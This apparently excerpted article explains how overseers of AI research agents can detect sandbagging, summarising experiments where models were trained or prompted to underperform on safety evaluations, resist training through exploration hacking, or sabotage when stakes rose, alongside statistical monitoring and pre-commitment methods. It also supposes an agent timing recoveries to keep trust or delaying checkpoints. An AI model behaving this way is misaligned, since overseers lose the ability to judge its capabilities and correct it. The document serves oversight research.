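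To test whether a model could keep sandbagging through further training, Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write faulty code whenever a programming task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases on tasks without the sign and 20% on tasks with it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code. A version that had been trained only lightly to underperform recovered much of its ability, while a version trained more heavily kept scoring low on the marked tasks. Both still did well on the unmarked tasks. A developer who saw only the results on marked tasks might have concluded that the model couldn't do them.

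Training with rewards had failed to restore the model's performance. When Jang and colleagues instead trained it on good solutions written by a smaller model, it recovered fully within about 100 training steps, because it no longer had to find the right answer through its own attempts.

Making a model this resistant to reinforcement learning took deliberate effort. In another programming test, the researchers only instructed the same model to underperform, and reinforcement learning restored its normal performance within 100 steps. A version trained to underperform kept scoring low for more than 500 steps. The experiment therefore shows that exploration hacking can work, but not that models are likely to do it on their own.

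### What evidence can an overseer seek?

An overseer who suspects sandbagging can look for evidence beyond the agent's log. Some checks need only another run, while others need access to the model's internals.

| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same task under different stakes | The agent does better in one version, so it has the ability and something about the other version held it back. | The agent may lack the ability, or it may have treated both versions alike. |
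| Another model, or a fresh run on the same branch | Somebody could make progress from these files. | The task may be too hard, or the fresh copies may have the same reason to hold back. |
| Further training to bring out ability | The model can do the task now, because it was hiding the ability or because it has just learned. | The ability is probably missing, if the training used correct solutions. |
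| Internal measurements | Something inside the model resembles known cases of deception or hidden ability. | Very little, unless the measurement has worked on similar models. |

Much of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). The UK AI Security Institute and its partners divided researchers into two teams. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless they received a secret password, and the other three were honest, though some had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

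After 160 hours of work, the investigators had judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest ones, and the only model they considered fit for use was one of the sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they had two out of five correct, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

Reading transcripts led to many of the misjudgments. An AI assistant that helped with the reading found one honest model's accuracy of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. An overseer who looks for deliberate mistakes in a research log could easily make the same error, since honest agents make plenty of strange mistakes.

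An overseer can check for sandbagging by changing the stakes of a task while keeping the work the same. For example, a classification problem might appear once as a spam filter and once as a monitor for AI agents. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison like this in *Propensities Please*, using Kimi K2.6, an open model that they had instructed to pursue a hidden goal. The model never sandbagged on plain data-analysis questions, but it sandbagged on 43% of them when a note said that high scores would count as a sign that it could sabotage research.

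That gap is good evidence that the model had the ability, because it answered the same kind of question properly without the note. But a note can change performance for innocent reasons, such as distraction, so the overseer should also try a harmless note of the same length.

The experiment shows even more clearly why a negative result is weak evidence. On many questions the model answered honestly, its reasoning included doubts that the note was real. Haroen and colleagues then trained it on invented documents that supported the note, and it sandbagged on 96% of the questions. The first comparison had missed more than half of this sandbagging. They say that finding no gap doesn't rule out sandbagging.

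This problem may get worse as models get better at recognizing tests, because a model that sees both versions of a task as tests may behave the same way in both. Anthropic connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are not rates of sandbagging, and cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how that awareness changed the model's behavior.

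**Other models and fresh runs.** If a new agent starts from the restructured program and reaches 78 in two experiments, the original agent's long struggle needs explaining. The original agent may still have been honest, because a fresh start can help honest agents too. When Cai and colleagues cleared an agent's conversation partway through a run, results improved on average. Several quick successes would be stronger evidence of sandbagging than one. If every fresh copy of the same model fails, the overseer should try a model from a different developer, which is less likely to share a motive to sandbag.

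Comparisons also depend on how capable the overseer expects a model to be. The investigators in the contest could use a small, honest model as a reference. One of the five suspects was the same model, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%, though they may have been less sure than that because the contest's rules rewarded confident answers. The reference model was also unusually good at tic-tac-toe, scoring 97%, so larger honest models could look as if they were losing on purpose.

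The investigators' most useful method was to train a model further on a single correct answer and see how much it improved. This exposed the model that sandbagged more broadly. The same method would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed, but they ran out of time to try it.

Honest models sometimes improved after training as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the investigators still suspected it. The size of the gain can also be misleading. The password raised the second sandbagger's score by only 13 points, far less than training did. A jump after training therefore only suggests what the model could do before.

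A negative result is stronger evidence if the model was trained on correct solutions than if it was trained only with rewards, because a model can resist reward-based training by exploration hacking. But an overseer of original research usually has no correct solution to train the model on. Training on a different task is a poor substitute. In the contest, it brought out the ability of the model that sandbagged broadly, but it didn't work against selective sandbagging. The overseer also needs permission to train the model, and a company that rents an agent over the internet may not have it.

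**Internal measurements.** A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. The investigators trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, then applied them to the models' test answers. The readings were correctly high for the broad sandbagger across many tests, but they were also high for some honest models. The probes gave no useful signal on the second sandbagger. The investigators didn't trust the probes, even where they were right.

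Another approach is to add small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This should make an honest model worse. When Jang and colleagues tried it on their underperforming model, performance on ordinary tasks fell steadily, while performance on the marked tasks rose for a while before it collapsed. A model that simply lacked the ability would be unlikely to improve this way. Taylor and colleagues got less clear results from a similar method, possibly because random changes can also improve an honest model that wasn't working at its best.

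None of these checks is reliable enough to rule out sandbagging on its own, and oversight in general may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### How often does it happen unprompted?

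Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained or instructed to underperform, so they could score detection methods against a known answer. In the contest, the password proved that the models had the ability, but it didn't prove intent in any rich sense, since the models had learned to do badly under certain conditions. A real agent that reasons about its motives might be easier or harder to catch.

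Such experiments also can't show how often agents sandbag in ordinary work. Finke and colleagues say that natural examples are limited, which is why researchers build their own. Haroen and colleagues first tried 13 open models in simple tests and found none that reliably hid bad behavior without being told to. The models mostly either behaved honestly or misbehaved while openly recognizing the test. Those tests weren't research projects, though, and they didn't include the strongest closed models.

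Jang and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving 12 leading models a test of virology knowledge. The models could read files that described their supposed training. Exploration hacking appeared in 23.3% of responses when the files gave the most detail, including a strategy for underperforming, and in 17.9% when they gave the least. When the researchers put the information in the models' instructions instead, exploration hacking was rare at the lowest level of detail. Many models reasoned about the training but did not then underperform.

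The 17.9% figure is worrying because these models were not specially trained to underperform, but it is not an estimate for everyday research. The researchers designed the situation to give the models a motive, and another language model judged the reasons behind each answer. No real training followed, so nobody could see whether the models would have kept underperforming. Taylor and colleagues note that the unprompted cases from 2024 also came from crafted scenarios.

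An overseer may therefore never learn why the agent's program stayed at 62. That may not matter for dealing with the regression itself. If fresh agents can reach 78 quickly from the same files, the overseer can give them the work and end the original run, whether its agent was stuck or holding back. The reason matters when the overseer decides whether to trust that agent with other work, especially work that nobody can easily check.

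## What can the score history alone tell an overseer?

Most checks for sandbagging need a second run, another model or permission to train the agent. An overseer with hundreds of runs to review may have only a list of scores for each. Those scores still give some evidence of why a regression happened, because recovery is more likely after some causes than others.

### Updating on a recovery

Suppose the overseer has retested both versions of the data-processing program and found no fault in the evaluator. Three explanations remain for the drop from 70 to 62: an honest plan, drift and sandbagging. The overseer gives each a probability, waits ten rounds of one experiment each, and checks whether the score has passed 70. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

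new probability of a cause = old probability × chance of this result under that cause / sum of the same products for all causes

The starting probabilities and the chances of no recovery in this table are hypothetical.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of no recovery | After no recovery | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 80% | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| Drift | 15% | 90% | 23% | 4% |
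| Sandbagging | 5% | 90% | 8% | 1% |

If the score doesn't recover, the product is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 for an honest plan, 0.135 for drift, and 0.045 for sandbagging. These add up to 0.58, so the probability of an honest plan is 0.40 / 0.58, or about 69%.

After ten disappointing rounds, an honest plan is still the most likely explanation, because it was much more likely at the start and half of all honest plans also fail to recover in time. An overseer who began with 65% for an honest plan and 20% for sandbagging would now put sandbagging at 28%. This result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which have to come from something other than this run's scores.

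The 95% probability of an honest plan after a recovery depends on the assumption that a sandbagging agent rarely recovers. But such an agent can choose when to recover, and it might release the work it has been holding back in the ninth round to keep the overseer's trust. If it recovers as often as an honest agent does, the probabilities after a recovery are about 91% for an honest plan, 3% for drift and 6% for sandbagging. Drift is then less likely than it was at the start, but sandbagging is slightly more likely.

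### Causes that predict the same curve

Drift was initially three times as likely as sandbagging, and it is still three times as likely after ten rounds without a recovery. Each cause had a 90% chance of producing that result, so applying Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

Collecting more scores of this kind doesn't help the overseer tell drift from sandbagging. If the same agent fails to recover from three separate regressions, and all three have the same cause, the probabilities become about 41% for honest plans, 44% for drift and 15% for sandbagging. The overseer now has good reason to think something is wrong, but drift is still about three times as likely as sandbagging.

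*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) states that if an agent's successful and unsuccessful runs produce the same distribution of scores, no test based on those scores can predict success better than random guessing. By the same reasoning, an overseer can't use scores alone to distinguish between any two causes that produce the same distribution of scores.

The test by Dyer and colleagues became almost useless when a strict limit made the sandbagging agent behave like an incompetent one. The test was a likelihood ratio, so by a theorem Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, no other test on the same scores could have separated the two agents better at the same error rate. Dyer and colleagues suggest changing what the agent believes instead. An agent that thinks the limit is lenient, or that it will have little freedom afterwards, has less reason to imitate incompetence, so its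 scores are easier to distinguish from those of an incompetent agent.

When the possible causes of a regression produce differently shaped curves, an overseer can learn more from the whole score history than from whether the score recovered. Drift through many small losses tends to produce a slow decline, while a restructuring produces one large drop, but a sandbagging agent could produce either.

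*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows the benefit and limits of examining a model's answers to individual test questions instead of its total score. One check looks for answers that don't fit the model's overall level, such as failures on easy questions from a model that passes hard ones. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, this check could expose selective sandbagging. It largely missed models that underperformed on everything, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Comparing those models with their own genuine performance revealed the change, but an overseer of new research seldom has such a baseline.

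Courts face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die in one person's care. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that investigators in these cases must also decide whether any killing took place, whereas most murder investigations begin with a known killing. Similarly, an overseer can't tell from a run of failed regressions alone whether anyone meant them to fail.

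### How often do regressions recover?

The 50% recovery rate for honest plans should come from records of earlier regressions. Published success stories are a poor source because every dip on a winning lineage is followed by a recovery. For example, the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent necessarily recovered from both of its dips, because it ends at the highest-scoring agent.

Those lineages are also a small part of a search. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected full records of 121 runs in which language models wrote and revised programs. The records cover 10,672 different programs, or about 88 per run. The typical winning lineage was six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most of each run's budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

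An inflated recovery rate makes a regression look more promising than it is, and makes an honest agent look worse when its plan fails. If the overseer believes that 90% of honest plans recover within ten rounds, then after ten rounds without recovery, the overseer's estimate that the plan was honest is 31% instead of 69%, and drift becomes the most likely explanation at 52%.

An overseer also can't always tell from the scores whether an unfinished regression will recover. After ten rounds, a plan that will succeed in the fifteenth may have the same scores as one that will never succeed. This makes the recovery rate uncertain. If an overseer has records of 100 regressions, of which 30 recovered, 30 clearly failed and 40 were still below the old score when the budget ran out, counting the unfinished ones as failures gives a recovery rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If all 40 would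 eventually have recovered, the true rate is 70%.

The usual statistical remedy is to estimate the rate in stages. At each stage, the overseer uses only the regressions that ran long enough to show what happened. For example:

1. All 100 regressions run for at least five rounds, and 20 recover in that time.
2. Of the remaining 80, 50 continue for another five rounds, and 10 of those recover.
3. The chance of no recovery by the tenth round is 80/100 × 40/50 = 0.64, so the estimated recovery rate is 36%.

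The 30 regressions that stopped after five rounds count in the first stage but not in the second. This works if they stopped for a reason unrelated to their prospects, such as a fixed budget. But a search usually abandons its worst-looking branches, so the 50 that continued were probably better than the 30 that stopped. The 36% estimate is therefore probably too high. The overseer can correct for this by picking some abandoned branches at random and running them longer.

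Tests that restart old branches require a record of every branch, with its parent, its scores, the reason it stopped and enough of the original files to restart it. Pelleriti and colleagues collected records detailed enough for such tests. They reran the prompts behind 36 programs ten times each, and the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score, so a jump in score that happened once may not happen again. One of the original programs had been a regression, and its typical rerun scored 11% higher than the original, which suggests that bad luck contributed to the drop. Pelleriti and colleagues don't report how often regressions recovered, but someone could calculate it from their data.

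Yan and colleagues report recovery rates in their study of data-science competitions. They counted a setback whenever a run fell below its own best score and a recovery when it climbed back.

| Group | Setbacks recovered | Recoveries that set a new best |
|---|---|---|
| Top humans | 79.4% | 95.9% |
| Codex | 89.0% | 56.2% |
| MLEvolve | 41.1% | 100.0% |

Multiplying Codex's two percentages shows that only about half of its setbacks led to a new best score, so the 89% is less impressive than it looks. The gap between the two agents also depends partly on what the researchers counted. Codex works on a single version, while MLEvolve grows a tree of versions. MLEvolve's figure includes the branches it abandoned and comes from only three runs. The human figure comes from public notebooks, which leave out experiments people kept private.

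These rates are still a poor guide to planned regressions, because a setback could be any drop in score, including an accidental one. The paper also doesn't explain how it counted setbacks that were unresolved when a run ended.

### Looking at every new score

An overseer who checks the scores after every round has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of raising one, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in twenty rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

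Repeated testing also causes false alarms in commercial monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied language models that grade the output of other AI products. A common way to monitor such a grader is to compare its recent scores with human scores, repeating a standard test at the 5% significance level after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

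A *sequential test* avoids the problem by keeping a running total of the evidence. One version, which Sadhuka and colleagues use, calculates a ratio after each round:

ratio = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail / probability of the scores so far if it will succeed

The ratio starts at 1, and the overseer raises an alarm if it reaches 20. In a run that will succeed, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the overseer looks. This follows from Ville's inequality. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the overseer sets the threshold at 1/α.

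Suppose a sound plan improves the program in 40% of rounds and a failing one in 20%, with each round independent. Each round without an improvement multiplies the likelihood ratio of a failing plan to a sound one by 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. Each improvement multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.4, which halves it. Eleven straight rounds without an improvement raise the ratio to about 24 and trigger the alarm. A single early improvement would delay the alarm until the fourteenth round, so a sandbagging agent could put it off by releasing a small gain now and then.

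The guarantee depends on having the right probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, then set the threshold according to how high the ratio climbed in runs that succeeded. Setting a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, their method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. Few overseers will have records of 59 successful regressions on similar tasks.

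With enough data, such a test can reduce wasted work. On one of six datasets, stopping the runs that looked likely to fail preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while processing 80% as much text. Protecting against false alarms can delay detection, however. In one comparison in *What Changed?* (2026), a test that remained valid under constant checking had no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect real changes.

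### Detecting a change partway through

An agent may make good progress for days and then start to drift. The ratio works badly here, because a long good stretch pushes it close to zero and it then needs many bad rounds to climb back. *Change-point detection* looks for the moment when the scores start to behave differently. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + weight of the latest result)

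The weight is the logarithm of the number that would have multiplied the ratio. In the example, a round without an improvement adds 0.29 and an improvement subtracts 0.69. The total can't fall below zero, so earlier successes can't offset a later decline. The overseer raises an alarm when the total crosses a chosen limit.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a CUSUM chart to track how many babies born at a Bristol hospital had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. For babies of first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.60%, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

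| Limit | Average births before a false alarm | Average births before detecting a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,730 | 710 |
| 1.5 | 4,420 | 1,300 |

Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer and real problems slower to detect. Sibanda and Sibanda preferred the lower limit because low scores were rare and the acceptable and unacceptable rates were close. With a higher limit, the hospital could easily have returned to its earlier, worse rate without an alarm.

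A guarantee on the average time before a false alarm is weaker than a limit on the chance of ever having one. *E-detectors* (2022) gives a general method for change-point detection that, like the sequential test, raises an alarm when a running measure of evidence reaches 1/α. A threshold of 20 limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% in the sequential test, but in change-point detection it guarantees only that the first false alarm takes at least 20 observations on average. An overseer who confused the two guarantees could see false alarms in many twenty-round regressions.

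Detection time also depends on the kind of change. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a monitor for prediction models needed 77 observations on average to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. If each observation were an experiment and an agent ran twelve an hour, those delays would be about six hours, sixteen hours and nearly seven days. These figures won't apply exactly to research agents, but a slow, local decline is a common form of drift, and a regression of twenty rounds is probably too short to reveal it.

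### What an alarm leaves open

The chart for first-time mothers raised two alarms in 2005, after 755 and 1,387 births. An alarm indicates a change in the rate, but Sibanda and Sibanda warn that it doesn't necessarily mean care has got worse. Only an investigation can find the cause, starting with a check that the data are accurate.

A sequential test may show that a research agent's run looks like earlier failures, but those failures could include drift, sandbagging and honest plans that didn't work. Change-point detection may show when the scores began to fall, but not why. Neither method will detect damage that the score doesn't reflect, such as the loss of the check for damaged records.

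Li separated two causes of a falling score, a worse product and a changed grader, by adding a measurement. The grader regularly rescored a fixed set of examples that people had labeled. Changes in the product couldn't affect those scores, so any change in them had to come from the grader. When Li switched to a different version of the grader, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs.

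An overseer can check the evaluator in a similar way, by regularly rescoring the stored version that scored 70. No such check on the scores can separate drift from sandbagging, because both act through the work the agent submits. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the agent does better when the stakes change.

Even an improvement after an alarm is hard to interpret. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that in English hospitals warned about high death rates, the relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert and by 52% after six months. But about one in five alerts may have been due to chance, and in those cases the rate would probably have returned to normal anyway. If an overseer warns an agent after an unusually bad stretch, the next scores will often be better even if the warning had no effect.

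## What should an overseer require before and during a regression?

An overseer who sees only the scores often can't tell why a regression failed. The best time to get more evidence is before the regression starts, because an agent can almost always explain a disappointing result afterwards. If the agent committed to a prediction beforehand, anyone can check whether it came true.

### What the agent should write down

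In the running example, the agent wants to keep building on the restructured program, which scores 62, and forecasts a score of 78. Before it continues, it should write a statement like this:

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Four fifths of the running time goes to work that several cores could share, and the blocks make sharing possible. |
| Intermediate result | By the fifth experiment, two cores will process separate blocks at the same time, in at most 60% of the time one core needs. |
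| Deadline | Twenty experiments. |
| Largest permitted loss | The score will not fall below 58. |
| Return point | The version that scored 70, stored where the agent can't change it. |

The intermediate result is probably the most useful item, because it can appear long before the score recovers. In the honest version of this example, the agent discovered on its fifteenth experiment that a software library could serve only one core at a time. A test with two cores would have revealed this by the fifth experiment and avoided the next ten.

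The intermediate result should be as close as possible to the final goal. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials in which agents developed algorithms for chip-design software. In one, the agents found exact solutions to a simplified model of a circuit, but the resulting physical design could still get worse. In another, a new method reduced the number of calls to a solver, but solving the whole problem at once was faster. Timing two cores on real input files is therefore a better test than counting how much of the code uses blocks.

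The overseer should measure the permitted loss against the stored 70, since small losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before. The overseer should also account for noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a version whose true score is 60 has about a 25% chance of scoring below 58. Averaging nine runs reduces that chance to about 2%.

Nobody should be able to rewrite the statement later. The system in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) enforces this. Its agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small language models. Before each training run, the agent writes a short paper about its method, and the system freezes the text. A monitor then compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. If the agent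 edits the code, it needs approval again. The agent's paper covers the method and the reasons for it but doesn't have to predict a result, so an agent planning a regression would need to add its prediction and deadline.

### When is the bet worth taking?

If the company keeps the version that scored 70 in service, a failed regression costs little more than the experiments. The overseer should allow it if

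p × G > A

where p is the chance that the regression succeeds within its budget, G is the gain over the incumbent if it does, and A is the expected gain from spending the same experiments on something else. With a gain of 8 points and an alternative worth 2, the regression breaks even at p = 2/8, or 25%.

A good intermediate test can make a less likely plan worth starting. Suppose the overseer gives the plan a 20% chance. Its expected gain is 1.6 points, which doesn't justify twenty experiments that could earn 2 points elsewhere. But suppose the two-core test succeeds for 90% of the plans that will eventually work and 30% of those that won't. The test then succeeds 42% of the time, and a success raises the plan's chance from 20% to 43%. A failure lowers it to about 3%, so the agent should go back to the 70 and spend the remaining fifteen experiments on ordinary improvements worth 1.5 points.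 The expected gain is now

0.42 × 0.43 × 8 + 0.58 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

which is better than the alternative. An easy test wouldn't have this effect. If 80% of the plans that won't work also passed it, a pass would raise the plan's chance only from 20% to 22%.

At each checkpoint, the overseer can apply the same rule to the remaining experiments, ignoring those already used. Short extensions then seem easy to justify. Five more experiments would gain about half a point elsewhere, so even a 6% chance of reaching 78 seems enough. But an agent granted ten such extensions will have used fifty extra experiments. A missed deadline is evidence against the plan, so the overseer should lower p before considering an extension, and should usually refuse a second one.

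If people have to use the weaker version in the meantime, the rule becomes

p × G > A + H

where H is the expected harm, measured in the same units as the gain. Suppose slower service during the regression costs the company as much as 2 points of lasting speed are worth. The plan then needs a chance of (2 + 2)/8, or 50%. This calculation works for slow service but not for every kind of harm. If the unfinished version might lose customers' records, the company should keep it out of service however promising the plan is.

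The probability of recovery, p, is the hardest number to estimate. An overseer can start from the recovery rate of similar regressions and adjust it according to how often this agent's earlier predictions came true. The agent's confidence in its new plan is much weaker evidence.

### How long should the agent keep trying?

In the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, agents dropped some ideas after one poor result and stuck with others through repeated bad reviews. Some newer systems limit the effort agents can spend on each idea, and others require a minimum.

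*Optimizing the Optimizer* (Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite a program for finding stable molecular shapes, trying to reduce the number of compute-intensive force calculations. If a promising idea fails, the agent may make up to three targeted repairs before it reassesses the idea. This limit is meant to stop the agent from adjusting settings for hours. The agent stores promising failures with a reason to revisit them and a suggested next experiment. After every rejection, the system returns to the best program so far, so an idea can get several chances without a weaker program replacing the best one.

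The better of the two main runs produced a program that needed 40% to 77% as many force calculations as Sella, the existing program it started from. These tests used new molecules and a more accurate way of calculating forces than the search had used. Both agents repaired partly broken ideas, but all the runs had the same instructions, so we can't tell whether the repair limit helped. The limit was also only a written instruction, whereas code decided which programs to accept.

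An overseer may want to limit both time and experiments, since an agent can do a lot of analysis between two scores. Claude Fable 5.1 took an average of 36 minutes between candidates, while GPT-6 Astra took 6, so three repairs would take about 1 hour 50 minutes at Fable's pace and 18 minutes at Astra's. Astra tried 672 candidates and Fable only 108, but Fable's final program was better.

Station, a research environment for several agents, instead sets a minimum time for which an agent must commit to a proposal. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) adapted it to research without a score. Each agent writes a proposal and commits to it for a fixed number of turns. A supervising agent allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is missing. Every 50 turns, the agents must stop and reassess their work.

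Du and Chung gave the agents questions from published papers, withheld the answers, and counted how many of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered. On one task, agents with both rules recovered 75.8% of the findings, compared with 57.9% without them, a difference of about two findings out of eleven. Without the rules, the largest drop was in findings that required agents to build on earlier results, where we would expect persistence to help.

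This is better evidence than a success story, but it comes from three runs of each version on one task. Du and Chung removed both rules together, so the benefit could have come from the reassessments. Committing to a direction also doesn't make it worthwhile. An author of the original paper rated 24 proposals that fell outside its findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5.

Several of the chip-design trials required at least eight hours of substantive work and set fixed criteria for success. The agents couldn't stop with a partial result or quietly switch to an easier problem. Even so, a program for arranging the parts of a chip missed its target of a 5% improvement on both sets of test problems. Participants used different prompts and tools, so the trials can't isolate the effect of the eight-hour minimum.

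An overseer can combine a minimum and a maximum. In the running example, the overseer could give the agent five experiments to produce the intermediate result and intervene during them only if the score fell below 58. If the two-core test then succeeded, the agent could have the other fifteen.

### Losses that the score misses

A recovered score can hide damage to something the evaluator doesn't measure, so the overseer should also list what must not get worse. Chen and colleagues do this with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Their system rejects a training method, whatever its main score, if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

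This rule prevents a collapse but allows substantial losses. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, and the interval extends about 6.4 points either way. Two intervals of that width stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that their rule misses drops below roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning method made the model worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the rule allowed all ten declines.

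Catching a 3-point drop this way would take about 3,600 questions. Unlike a check on successive versions, the rule compares every method with the same untrained model, so small losses can't accumulate from one baseline to the next. But Chen and colleagues didn't run their system without the rule, so its effect on the final results is unknown.

Another protection is a final test on data the agent has never used. Shin scored each final forecasting method once on later data, and only two of the three beat a simple average of the forecasts. The run that failed had improved its score near the end by blending in a second method. An earlier variant without the blend had a worse search score (1.31 against 1.22, where lower is better) but did better on the later data. Its error there was 1.02 times that of the simple average, compared with 1.09 times for the blended version.

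Going back to the earlier variant would have looked like a regression in the log. The final test gave a reason to go back, although with only 36 quarters of later data, the difference could be due to chance. Shin's fixed evaluator and full log alone couldn't have revealed this problem.

The chip-design trials show why the final test needs new inputs. One program passed hundreds of checks by returning stored solutions to known problems. The circuits worked, but when researchers tried inputs with no stored solution, they found that the program lacked the general method it was supposed to contain.

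In the running example, the overseer should run the final test at the end of the regression, before the new version replaces the one that scored 70. The test should include new files, damaged records and each kind of input that matters to customers, much as the wildfire audit looked at separate regions. If the overseer reports the results to the agent at every checkpoint, the agent can start adapting the program to the test.

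### Undoing changes that stop paying off

A single deadline doesn't work well for an agent that keeps changing itself, because an early change may pay off only through later ones that it made possible. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a rule for this situation. The *success-story algorithm* keeps a change only while the agent's long-term reward rate supports it:

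1. Before each change, save the parts that it will replace, and record the time and the total reward so far.
2. At a checkpoint, calculate the average reward per unit of time since the latest surviving change. Compare it with the average since the surviving change before that, or since the start if there is none.
3. If the average since the latest change is higher, keep the remaining changes. Otherwise undo the latest change and repeat step 2.

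After each checkpoint, the surviving changes satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward by time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes. Suppose an agent makes change A at time 40, when its total reward is 60, and change B at time 80, when its total is 150.

| Checkpoint | Average since the start | Average since A | Average since B | Result |
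|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 100, total reward 200 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.50 | Keep both |
| Time 120, total reward 230 | 1.92 | 2.13 | 2.00 | Undo B, keep A |

B looked good at first, but by time 120 the average since B was below the average since A. The rule needs no forecast, and it counts the time spent on learning and testing against the agent.

A change that temporarily lowers the reward can survive if the checkpoint comes late enough. For a research agent, the reward could be the number of points added to the incumbent's score. Suppose the incumbent scores 70, and ordinary edits had been adding 0.1 points per experiment before the restructuring. If the first checkpoint comes after ten experiments that all score below 70, the restructuring has added nothing, so the rule would undo it. If the first checkpoint comes after twenty experiments and the program has reached 78, the restructuring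 has added 0.4 points per experiment and would stay.

The choice of checkpoints is therefore important, but Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no generally good way to make it in advance, because nobody knows how long a reward will take to arrive. They let the agent learn when to trigger a checkpoint. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, presents this as a strength, since the agent can wait until its reward statistics are reliable. Under oversight, however, the overseer should set the checkpoints, because an agent that controls them could postpone the check that would undo its work.

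The researchers tested the algorithm on a program that learned to reach increasingly distant goals in a simulated maze. The program needed 873,000 steps in total with the undo rule and 1.82 million without it. By the end, the version with the rule had kept 63 changes, while the other had accumulated 996. In a second version of the experiment, learning started afresh whenever the set of goals changed, and the rule reduced the total from 1.67 million steps to 1.05 million.

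In one case, the rule helped after the program had found the fifth goal and become too specialized in the simplest route to it. After a period without enough reward, the algorithm undid some of that learning, and the program found the sixth goal sooner. The results are good evidence for undoing changes that stop bringing enough reward. They don't show how long it is best to wait before doing so, because the comparison was with a program that never undid anything, not with one that reversed every loss immediately.

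The algorithm also learns from only one history. It may keep a useless change because something unrelated raised the reward soon afterwards, or discard a good one after a run of bad luck. An overseer can reduce this problem by testing the program again with and without the change, which an agent limited to a single sequence of events can't do.

### Who can judge the stated reason?

None of these results exist when the overseer decides whether to start a regression, so the overseer has to judge whether the proposed mechanism is believable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well language models make a similar judgment. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

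With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% may not be better than guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. It must have done much worse on pairs about the same question, which are more like the choice an overseer usually faces, between two plans for the same program.

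A model that is excellent at carrying out tasks may still be a poor judge of which proposal experts will prefer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

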